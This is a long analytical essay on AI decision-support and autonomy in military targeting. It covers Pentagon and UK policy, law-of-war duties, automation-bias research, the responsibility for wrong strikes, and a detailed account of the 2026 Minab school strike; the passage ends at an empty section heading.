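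The US military is reconsidering the human role in targeting. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish the revision. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", in which a person initiates actions, and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", an arrangement known as human on the loop. A new chapter on the future adds that the speed of war and enemy advances in AI may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

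Both statements can be true, since the chapter concerns the future and the official was describing the present. But "actions" could mean sending a drone to take a second look or releasing a bomb, and few people would mind software initiating the first. The official's assurance is similarly unclear, because it covers only "critical" decisions, which may or may not include adding a building to a target list.

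### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's main rule on the subject is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself counts as autonomous even if a person supervises it and can override it. Designers must ensure that both the commander and the operator can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

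The standard does not require a person to approve each strike. In War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the directive calls the belief that it does a myth, and suggests dropping terms like "human in the loop" because they create confusion. People can exercise their judgement earlier. For example, a commander might establish that the only large ships in a stretch of sea are enemy warships, activate a weapon that attacks large ships there, and let the weapon choose among them. The same choice would be hard to call appropriate near a ferry port. The standard does not set a minimum time, a minimum amount of evidence or a number of reviewers.

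The directive also requires developers to test hardware and software rigorously, and senior officials to review some autonomous weapons both before development and again before use in the field. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, the people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

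The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons covers only weapon systems, so it appears not to cover Maven Smart System, which is a decision support system. If engineers connected Maven to a missile battery that fired without anyone's approval, the combination would be an autonomous weapon and the directive would apply.

Softer guidance applies to decision-support software. In 2021 the Pentagon set out six tenets for responsible AI, including testing and real-time monitoring, in a memo that does not have the force of a departmental instruction. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of these projects identify targets automatically or support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed,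 report shows* (2026) reports that most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the software continuously once it was in use. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, and some were at an early stage, but the answers came from people building the software rather than its critics.

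The directive is due to change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, the president gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked how the Pentagon would reduce them if it shortened testing or curtailed the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. No updated text appears to be public, so the 2023 wording is the latest available. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the definitions rather than completely rewriting them.

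Congress may extend the standard to planning. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June that the Senate's draft defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would apply the wording used for autonomous weapons to much decision-support software. The draft does not define that judgement, so it would keep the wording's main weakness.

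### "Meaningful human control"

Many campaigners want a stronger standard, which they call meaningful human control. No treaty defines the term, but people who use it generally want someone to understand what a weapon will attack and how it will behave, to have enough time and information to judge whether the attack is right, and to be able to stop it. Predictability matters because, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains, the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where.

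An officer can have meaningful control over a weapon without approving every shot. Suppose an officer switches on a ship's automatic gun for two minutes in an empty stretch of sea, knows what kinds of object trigger it, and watches it, ready to switch it off. Many supporters of the standard could accept that, but not an officer who approves every strike from a list without knowing what data the software used.

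The British government uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", which Tollast and colleagues describe as its way of implementing meaningful human control. "Involvement" is the weaker word, since a person can be involved in a process without controlling it. None of the three phrases specifies how much human judgement is required. Applying them to specific people at their screens helps show what they would require in practice.

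### Three reviewers

In this example, which uses invented numbers, Captains Reid, Shaw and Moran work in three different headquarters. In each one, software has recommended 100 strikes on supposed missile launchers, but ten of the targets are civilian trucks.

Reid has 15 minutes for each target and examines the raw imagery before reading the software's label. She rejects eight of the ten trucks. Shaw has 30 seconds for each target and a confidence score. He rejects only one truck, because the software recommended targets that scored highly and so most of the trucks have high scores. Moran sees only the 15 cases that the software flags as unusual, and the other 85 strikes go ahead without her. Five of the trucks are among her 15 cases. Like Reid, she has the imagery and 15 minutes for each case, and she rejects four of the five trucks.

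| Reviewer | Targets reviewed | Total review time | Trucks struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reid | 100 | 25 hours | 2 |
| Shaw | 100 | 50 minutes | 9 |
| Moran | 15 | 3 hours 45 minutes | 6 |

Who decides a strike depends on how deciding is defined. If it means that no strike happens without a person's consent, Reid and Shaw decide all 100 strikes and Moran decides 15. The term "in the loop" is based on this definition. Reid and Shaw do not differ under this definition, because each has a veto.

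A second account adds that the person's answer must depend on the facts. We can test this by comparing a reviewer's approval rates for real launchers and for trucks. Suppose Reid and Shaw both approve 88 of the 90 launchers, or about 98 percent. Reid approves 20 percent of the trucks, a gap of 78 percentage points, while Shaw approves 90 percent, a gap of 8 points. Someone who approved everything would have a gap of zero. Both reviewers press the same button, but by this test Reid makes an informed decision and Shaw hardly makes one.

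Shaw's position is worse still if the score is his only evidence. Suppose he rejects every target scored below 0.8 and approves the rest. A line of code could do the same, and the real decision was the choice of 0.8, which an engineer or a senior officer may have made months earlier. Shaw contributes something of his own only if he happens to have information the software lacks, such as that a friendly patrol entered the village an hour ago. If he does, 30 seconds is enough time to use it.

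On a third account, whoever sets a general rule decides all the cases that fall under it. Moran's superiors would then have decided the 85 strikes she never saw when they chose which cases the software should refer to her. Armed forces already work this way to some extent, because rules of engagement settle many cases before they arise. But the person who writes such a rule has not looked at the individual target. A commander who permits crews to strike launchers in open country cannot decide in advance whether a particular long vehicle is a launcher.

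Reid therefore makes the decision under both of the first two accounts, and Shaw only under the first. Moran makes it under both in 15 cases and under neither in the other 85. The second account seems the right standard for attacks on ground targets when there is time to spare, because human review is meant to prevent wrong strikes, and a veto can prevent them only if the reviewer has some way to recognise one.

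Moran's headquarters hits fewer trucks than Shaw's even though nobody looks at most of its targets, so it doesn't follow that a person should approve every strike in all circumstances. If a new rule made Moran spread the same time over all 100 targets, she would have 2 minutes and 15 seconds for each and might end up in Shaw's position. But her results depend on which cases the software refers to her. If it picked 15 at random, they would contain 1.5 trucks on average. She would catch 1.2 of them, and her headquarters would still strike 8.8 trucks, about as many as Shaw's. If the software refers only the cases in which its confidence is low, she will never see its high-confidence mistakes, which are the kind a good decoy causes.

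Shaw's conditions resemble those described in the best-known testimony from a real war. In 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, which they said had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) quotes one officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each proposed target and called himself "a stamp of approval". Sources also said an internal check had found about one in ten identifications to be wrong.

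The Israeli military disputes this account. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and says a listing there does not by itself make anyone a lawful target. It also says that analysts using Habsora, another of its systems, must investigate each suggestion independently and get an authorised officer's approval. The officers whose account it disputes are anonymous, and nobody outside the military has audited the error rate. Both sides agree that a person approved the strikes, but they disagree about how much that person knew. A rule that requires only approval could not settle that disagreement.

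### What the law requires before an attack

The law of war comes closer to a test of information than the phrases do. The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United Kingdom is a party to it, Israel is not, and the United States signed but never ratified it. The United States accepts a general duty to take feasible precautions, as part of customary law and its own military policy, but not every detail of the treaty.

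Article 57 applies to the people who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and decide against an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the military advantage. They must also warn civilians of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it. If it later becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, someone must cancel or suspend the attack.

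States generally take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. The same officer may therefore have to spend 30 minutes checking in one case and 30 seconds in another. If a warehouse will still be there tomorrow and a new satellite picture is an hour away, an officer who approves the strike from a score alone has not done everything feasible. If a missile is one minute from a ship, looking at the track and sending one more identification request may be all that anyone can do, so Shaw's 30 seconds could be lawful in that case but unlawful for the warehouse.

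A harder case arises when the air force creates its own time pressure. A commander who demands 1,000 targets an hour from ten reviewers might argue that they had only 36 seconds for each target. That argument carries some weight if the enemy is about to fire and every target matters, but it is weak if the targets are fixed and the commander could have struck fewer of them or assigned more staff. Accepting it in the second case would let an air force reduce its legal duty by speeding up its schedule.

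The duty also includes judging whether a strike would cause excessive harm, as well as identifying the target. A label reading "launcher 0.87" is evidence about the object but contains nothing about the family in the next house, so it isn't enough for that judgment. Shaw can't make the judgment from his screen either. Reid might be able to, if her imagery is recent and wide enough to show the surroundings.

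Software can raise the standard as well as weaken it. Bloomberg's report in NDTV describes targeting experts who hope software will automatically check target records against public sources such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Such a check might catch errors like the out-of-date record behind the strike on the school in Minab. A force that could run this check in two seconds would find it very hard to argue that doing so was not feasible.

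Article 36 applies earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty sets no procedure for this review and does not require states to publish the result. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy instead.

Whether Article 36 covers decision-support software is debatable. A program that draws boxes on a map is not a weapon, but the article also covers any new "means or method" of warfare, and software that determines which targets an officer sees can change how a force fights. On the stronger reading, a state should review such software when people will rely on it to choose what to attack, but need not review a program that only schedules tankers. Updates complicate any such review because engineers can retrain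 some models overnight or faster. Approval of last month's version does not necessarily cover tonight's, so reviewers would have to decide in advance how large a change requires a new review.

### "Automation by default, human by exception"

Both articles bind Britain, and its Digital Targeting Web will test them. According to POST, the British Parliament's research office, the web will be a series of connected systems. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published on 3 November 2026, puts the pledged funding at more than £1 billion. The government has committed to delivering a first working version in 2026 and the full web in 2027.

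In slides for an industry day in March 2026, the ministry's Defence Targeting Enterprise listed "automation by default, human by exception" among its strategic principles, Tollast and colleagues report. Read literally, this would put British officers in Moran's position, but the slogan does not specify which tasks it covers. If it covers copying coordinates from one database to another, few people would want an officer to approve each copy. If it covers the legal check or the final approval, some strikes would go ahead without anyone having examined the target. The word "automation", rather than "autonomy", may suggest the milder reading but doesn't guarantee it. Tollast and colleagues found that British practitioners lack a common understanding of how their role will change.

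The UK Ministry of Defence says publicly that it has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon" and that weapons that identify, select and attack targets must have context-appropriate human involvement. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* quotes both statements in a report on Asgard, an army programme for which 26 companies won contracts in January 2026. Critics told the magazine that faster targeting decisions would inevitably lead to more civilian casualties.

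The ministry can keep its promise about weapons while following its slogan about the process that supplies them with targets. That is a reason to regard the promise as incomplete. A more informative promise would list the steps a person must always carry out, such as confirming what the target is and judging the likely civilian harm, and state what that person must be able to see.

The promise about weapons may also change. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that UK defence officials were considering ending the requirement that humans always choose targets. One of them said that Britain's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". Tollast and colleagues often heard a similar argument about legal and ethical safeguards. The argument is serious for air defence and for drones whose radio links the enemy has jammed, because a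 force that waits for a person to decide may lose. But it is a poor argument for removing the human from a decision to strike a warehouse, since Britain's duties under Article 57 still apply when an enemy ignores them, and hitting the wrong building wastes a missile.

### The Geneva talks

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They define autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon does. A decision-support system leaves at least the decision to engage to a person, so it falls outside the definition. Read literally, the definition keeps such a system out of the talks even if the person spends only 20 seconds on that decision.

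This limit has reasonable grounds. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and they have struggled to agree on the narrower subject. A treaty on decision support would have to distinguish targeting software from maps, databases and weather forecasts, which officers also consult before an attack. Existing law applies to whoever approves the strike. According to GreatReporter, a program that suggests a target involves a different chain of responsibility from a weapon that fires by itself.

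One objection to a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons but ignores decision support is that its limit depends on a system's design, while the danger depends partly on how people use the system. It makes little difference to someone in a misidentified truck whether a machine fired by itself or an officer pressed a button first. A government could comply with such a treaty by adding a person who approves everything. Negotiators could meet this objection without covering every database, for example by defining what information and how much time a person needs before their approval counts as human intervention.

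The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, the parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend its legal form. In *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

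About 100 countries supported a proposal for binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that several formal meetings were cancelled during the week because of Russia's procedural objections. Experts had already agreed on possible elements of an instrument before the conference, so work over the two years can build on those. But the consensus rule will still let any one country block the result, and nothing in the outcome suggests that the result will cover decision support.

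### Who answers for a wrong strike

Suppose software labels a bus as a launcher and a strike kills the passengers. The analyst, the commander and the vendor can each truthfully say that the mistake depended on somebody else. The analyst had 30 seconds and saw a high score. The commander relied on the analyst, as commanders must when they approve many strikes a day. The vendor's software met the accuracy its contract required, on pictures that the military supplied, and the vendor had told the military that a person should check every result.

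The argument that responsibility gets lost rests on two premises. The first is that we can fairly blame people for an outcome only if they could have foreseen it and had some control over it. The second is that the software divides knowledge and control among so many people that nobody has enough of both. The vendor's engineers understand how the model fails but do not know where the military will use it. The analyst sees the target but not the training data, and the commander controls the pace of the work but sees neither. If both premises hold, a wrongful death can occur for which no individual deserves blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

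The military reply is that the commander is responsible, and always has been, even for what others carry out. In the 2026 American doctrine that Bloomberg reviewed, commanders are responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their area and for compliance with the law of war, whichever automated tools they use. Commanders already rely on scouts who may be mistaken and bombs that may miss, and choosing to rely on software is the same kind of decision. The rule also gives them a reason to find out how good the software is before they trust it.

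This reply is convincing about who must answer for a strike by explaining it, correcting what went wrong and perhaps losing a command, but it does not settle criminal guilt. "Command responsibility" has a narrower meaning in international criminal law, where a commander is guilty if troops under his or her control committed crimes that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish. A program cannot commit a crime, and an analyst who honestly believed a false label probably has not committed one either, so there may be no crime for which the commander could be guilty.

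Honest mistakes went unpunished long before AI, but software can widen this gap in accountability by making ignorance easier to excuse. A commander can be faulted for not knowing that a system was unreliable only if someone had measured its errors and passed on the result. Three of ten project officials could not tell government auditors whether anyone would monitor their software after deployment, so many commanders may never receive that information.

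An inquiry may also blame the wrong person. If it looks for the human decision, it will find Shaw's, because his name is on the approval. But others gave him 30 seconds, withheld the imagery and set the minimum score, and they had more power than he did to prevent the error. Responsibility should be assigned according to that power. A force should therefore record what each reviewer saw and for how long, and name the officer who approved the thresholds and the daily target rate. In most cases where no one seems responsible, those records would show who was. Whatever an inquiry concludes about individuals, the state remains responsible under international law for what its armed forces do.

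### Anthropic and the Pentagon

If a vendor shares some responsibility for how the military uses its software, it has a claim to set conditions on that use. In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose Claude model the military used with Maven during the war with Iran, disagreed over whether the company could set such conditions. According to NDTV, Anthropic insisted that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that the company refused to work on domestic surveillance.

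Supporters of such limits argue that a developer knows its model's weaknesses better than most customers do and should not have to supply it for a use it considers unsafe. Opponents argue that elected governments and their commanders answer for military operations, and that a supplier that could forbid a lawful use would have power over those operations without the same accountability. Anthropic had agreed to provide decision support, which was not part of the dispute.

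Klare reports that by May the government had barred the company from serving the US military and recruited others, including OpenAI, to replace it. In the June memorandum, the president also directed agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. By 1 October 2026, a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to a headline on the page of C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

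## Relying on the software: how review fails, and the Minab school strike

Captain Shaw, the invented reviewer who had 30 seconds and a confidence score for each target, approved nine of the ten civilian trucks on his list. He had no imagery and almost no time, so he could hardly have checked anything. His approvals look like automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output without their usual checks, but training him to be more sceptical of computers would change little.

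### Bias, overload, justified trust and distrust

Giving a reviewer the time and information he lacked shows whether he was overloaded or has automation bias. Shaw, for example, might get the imagery and 15 minutes for each target. If he then studies the imagery and rejects most of the trucks, he was overloaded before. He has automation bias if he reads the score and approves the strike without opening imagery he would have examined had there been no score.

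Agreeing with software is often sensible. Suppose a program correctly sorts 95 percent of vehicles into launchers and trucks, an analyst working alone gets 85 percent right, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the program is right about 77 percent of the time. An analyst with no other evidence should usually accept the program's answer, and one who refuses to because the program once made an obvious mistake will be wrong more often. Researchers call this excessive distrust algorithm aversion.

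Trust in the software is justified only for the kinds of cases on which someone has measured its performance. A program that correctly identifies 95 percent of vehicles in fresh video may not help an analyst decide whether a ten-year-old record of a building is still correct.

Psychologists also distinguish errors of commission from errors of omission. An error of commission is following a wrong recommendation, such as approving a strike on a truck that the software has mislabelled as a launcher. An error of omission is missing a problem because the software raised no alarm. For example, a reviewer might not check the date of a target record because he assumes the software would have warned him if it were old.

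### What the experiments found

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both kinds of error in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students watched gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with the help of a computer aid that usually alerted them correctly when something needed attention. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded 59 percent of the time, against 97 percent for those without it. Both groups could see the gauges, so a lack of information doesn't explain the difference. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

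Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied automation bias in a national security setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants then received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers varied how competent they said the adviser was. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. Task difficulty and the description of the adviser also affected the results.

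The survey compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not train anyone, so it can't establish that a short introductory course could make officers more trusting without making them better judges. Its participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people operate a simulated armed drone. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one of them from memory when it reappeared without its mark. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire. In both experiments, with 135 and 423 people, participants usually reversed their identification when the robot disagreed. Accuracy fell from about 70 percent for their first answers to about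 50 percent for their final ones.

Nobody had told the participants that the robot was guessing, and they had only glimpsed the picture, so deferring to a second observer was not foolish in itself. The result shows how easily unsure people replace their own judgement with advice of unknown quality. It is weaker evidence that people ignore proof in front of them, which the cockpit study tested more directly.

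Specialists can also rely too much on software. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
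|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the scans right when the suggestion was wrong. None of these experiments tested targeting staff with a real strike list, and the size of the effect varies too much between tasks to apply any of the percentages to an air operations centre. The experiments still give good reason to expect that staff there would check somewhat less when relying on software, and that the drop would be larger among inexperienced staff.

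### Do people and machines catch each other's mistakes?

Cameron Stanley's claim that people and machines can catch each other's mistakes is true if each notices errors the other misses. How much this helps depends on what reviewers do once they know software is also involved.

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 5 percent of them are wrong. A reviewer who examines the evidence independently catches 80 percent of the errors, while one who assumes that the software has already checked catches only 20 percent. The air force then buys better software, which halves the error rate but proposes ten times as many targets:

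| Targets proposed | Wrong proposals | Let through by the independent reviewer | Let through by the trusting reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, with 5% wrong | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 10,000, with 2.5% wrong | 250 | 50 | 200 |

With the independent reviewer, the better software halves the chance that a proposal is wrong and still gets approved, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. But the reviewer now handles ten times as many proposals, so the force attacks five times as many wrong targets. An official could truthfully cite the lower error rate to claim that the process had become safer. To keep the number of wrong strikes at ten, the reviewer would have to catch 96 percent of the errors despite the larger workload.

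Better software can also make the reviewer miss a larger share of its errors, because those errors become rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. If rarer software errors had a similar effect on the reviewer, and the catch rate fell from 80 to 70 percent, 75 of 250 wrong targets would get through instead of 50.

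A second reviewer helps only if that person works from different evidence. Two independent reviewers who each catch 80 percent of the errors would let through two of the original 50. If both rely on the same false database entry, they will tend to approve the same wrong targets. This appears to be what happened before American missiles hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the 2026 war.

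### How the Minab school stayed on the target list

Researchers outside the US government have used satellite images, video and the names of the dead to confirm some of the story. Almost everything known about what happened inside the US military comes from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists, and several outlets repeat the same few investigations.

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the American target database, had classified the building as military. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that the label was still in place when the agency passed the target to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Officers there used the outdated data to create the coordinates.

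Each entry in the database has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it current. A Washington Post report, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), quotes a person familiar with the process who thought either the DIA or Central Command's own intelligence staff was probably responsible for this entry. This uncertainty is a weakness because each organisation could assume the other was checking.

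By then the site looked quite different. The Post's analysis of satellite images found that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015, and that separate entrances had been added by early 2016. The New York Times found that watchtowers were gone, the walls had been painted blue and pink, and a sports field had been marked out. The school was also easy to find online. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) cites archived copies of the school's official website.

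At least one American analyst noticed that the building was a school. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, the fullest retelling of a Bloomberg investigation based on more than two dozen current and former officials, dates the discovery to 2019. It reports that analysts noted the changes at the site in a system that was not connected to the main target database. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that an American official separately told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school about seven years before the strike. The two accounts agree on the most important point, that the school was identified years in advance, though the same officials may have spoken to both news organizations.

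The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, explains how such a note could get lost. The main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to it, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

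The New York Times reported in June, according to NDTV, that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. Images of that age would date from about 2019, but a commercial image from 2018 already showed the painted walls and the football pitch. The age of the images therefore may not fully explain the mistake. The reviewers may have had poorer images, or may have looked at the right place without recognising the school.

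After diplomatic talks collapsed, staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets in a matter of days, according to The New Indian Express. Zee News, also following Bloomberg, reports that Maven did in minutes much of the work on proposed target lists that had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, including checking that each target suited the operation's aims. The Post's sources said the volume may have overwhelmed the DIA's analysts, and that older targets may not have been vetted again.

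Staff had ways to catch the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that people usually review targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send anything odd for a detailed computer comparison of old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. American doctrine also includes target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. The Decoder reports that nobody has established whether Central Command used it.

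A specialist in civilian harm might also have asked what surrounded the naval base, but officials told Bloomberg that none reviewed the site. Such a review was not mandatory, and Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut these posts across the Pentagon. Wes Bryant, a former official in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that the cuts had also stopped the office's work on updating no-strike lists, which record schools, hospitals and other protected places. He said staff had known the lists were out of date.

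Maven suggested targets for the campaign, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to the Post. NDTV reports that the school, still classified as a Guard facility, was among the targets recommended for the first day. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed it, and officials cited by The New Indian Express said confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. Some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but the officials could not explain why they had expected this.

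The missiles struck late in the morning of 28 February. The war had begun, so teachers were sending the children home, and parents were arriving to collect them. Bloomberg's sources counted two Tomahawk cruise missiles, while Just Security, a legal analysis site, and some witnesses describe three strikes.

### How many people died

Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. According to the Associated Press, the group's full range is 157 to 168 deaths. In April, the prosecutor of Minab county announced a final total of 156, down from an earlier figure of 168. The final total included 120 pupils and an unborn child.

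Some reports give higher totals. Stewart and Ali cite Iranian officials who say more than 175 children and teachers died. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* gives an Iranian state media figure of 182 deaths, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. A total close to 157 has the best support because Airwars looked for independent sources for the names on the official list.

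### Was it automation bias?

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to ordinary human failure. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had gathered intelligence and compiled the target lists over many years. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at satellite imagery or a simple internet search could have prevented it. Six months later, Bloomberg's sources listed overreliance on AI among the causes.

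These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they concern different failures. People made the original error years before the war, when they failed to update the record. The later accounts are about why nobody corrected it in February 2026. A reviewer who wrongly expects software to detect old data has also made a human mistake, so "humans, not AI" is a poor way to divide the blame. Albergotti may be right that a program designed to compare new images with old records would have caught the error, but there is no public evidence that anyone ran such a program on this target.

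Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software to be at fault. The company has an interest in saying so, but its statement is consistent with the claim that staff relied too heavily on the software. If Maven was not designed to find stale records, the staff who counted on it to do so misunderstood the tool. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, and that users commonly understand such tools differently from what the contract says. A supplier that knows this could warn them.

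CNN's reporting is harder to reconcile with the idea that people waited for a warning that never came. According to *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026), three sources told the network that senior officials had received messages that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. If commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", to avoid delaying the target lists, as two of the sources said, then they were not showing automation bias.

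Both accounts could be true of different people. Senior commanders may have seen the alerts and proceeded, while more junior staff saw only a target in Maven with no warning attached. It is also unclear whether the alerts named the school or covered a large part of the database. If the alerts appeared on hundreds of records, commanders may have started to ignore them, but would still have known that much of the list was old.

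The evidence is strong that the record was out of date, and fairly strong that several human checks failed to correct it. The evidence for automation bias is weaker. It consists of anonymous statements about what some staff expected, with no figure for how many people were involved and no description of what they would have checked without Maven. Haste and overload could explain many of the same failures.

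American forces made a very similar mistake in 1999, long before Maven. The CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and the airstrike killed three people. According to The New York Times, military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. They relied too much on another organisation, just as some staff in 2026 reportedly relied too much on software. Maven let planners move many more old records from a database to a strike list in a few days.

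### The inquiries

The Pentagon has not published its own investigation. A general from outside Central Command led it, and members of Congress say he submitted a first version in April. In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 26 November, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not released the findings. By comparison, after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and explained the strike in less than a month.

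The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completing it. Officials describe the investigation as nearly finished, but the Pentagon calls it ongoing and could avoid the deadline for as long as it declined to call the report complete.

American officials have stopped short of accepting responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that preliminary findings had "correlated" the attack with US strikes. He also said the school stood on an active cruise missile base. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." In July he said nobody would ever be able to establish what happened.

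A UN-backed fact-finding mission reached a much firmer conclusion in September. According to Hindustan Times, it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and in a second strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd. The mission said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence", NDTV reported. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

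"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission's report is not binding. The White House's reply, as reported, did not address the old record or the missing checks. If CNN's sources are right that commanders knew the data were stale, the mission's case is stronger, because the strike is harder to excuse as an honest mistake.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

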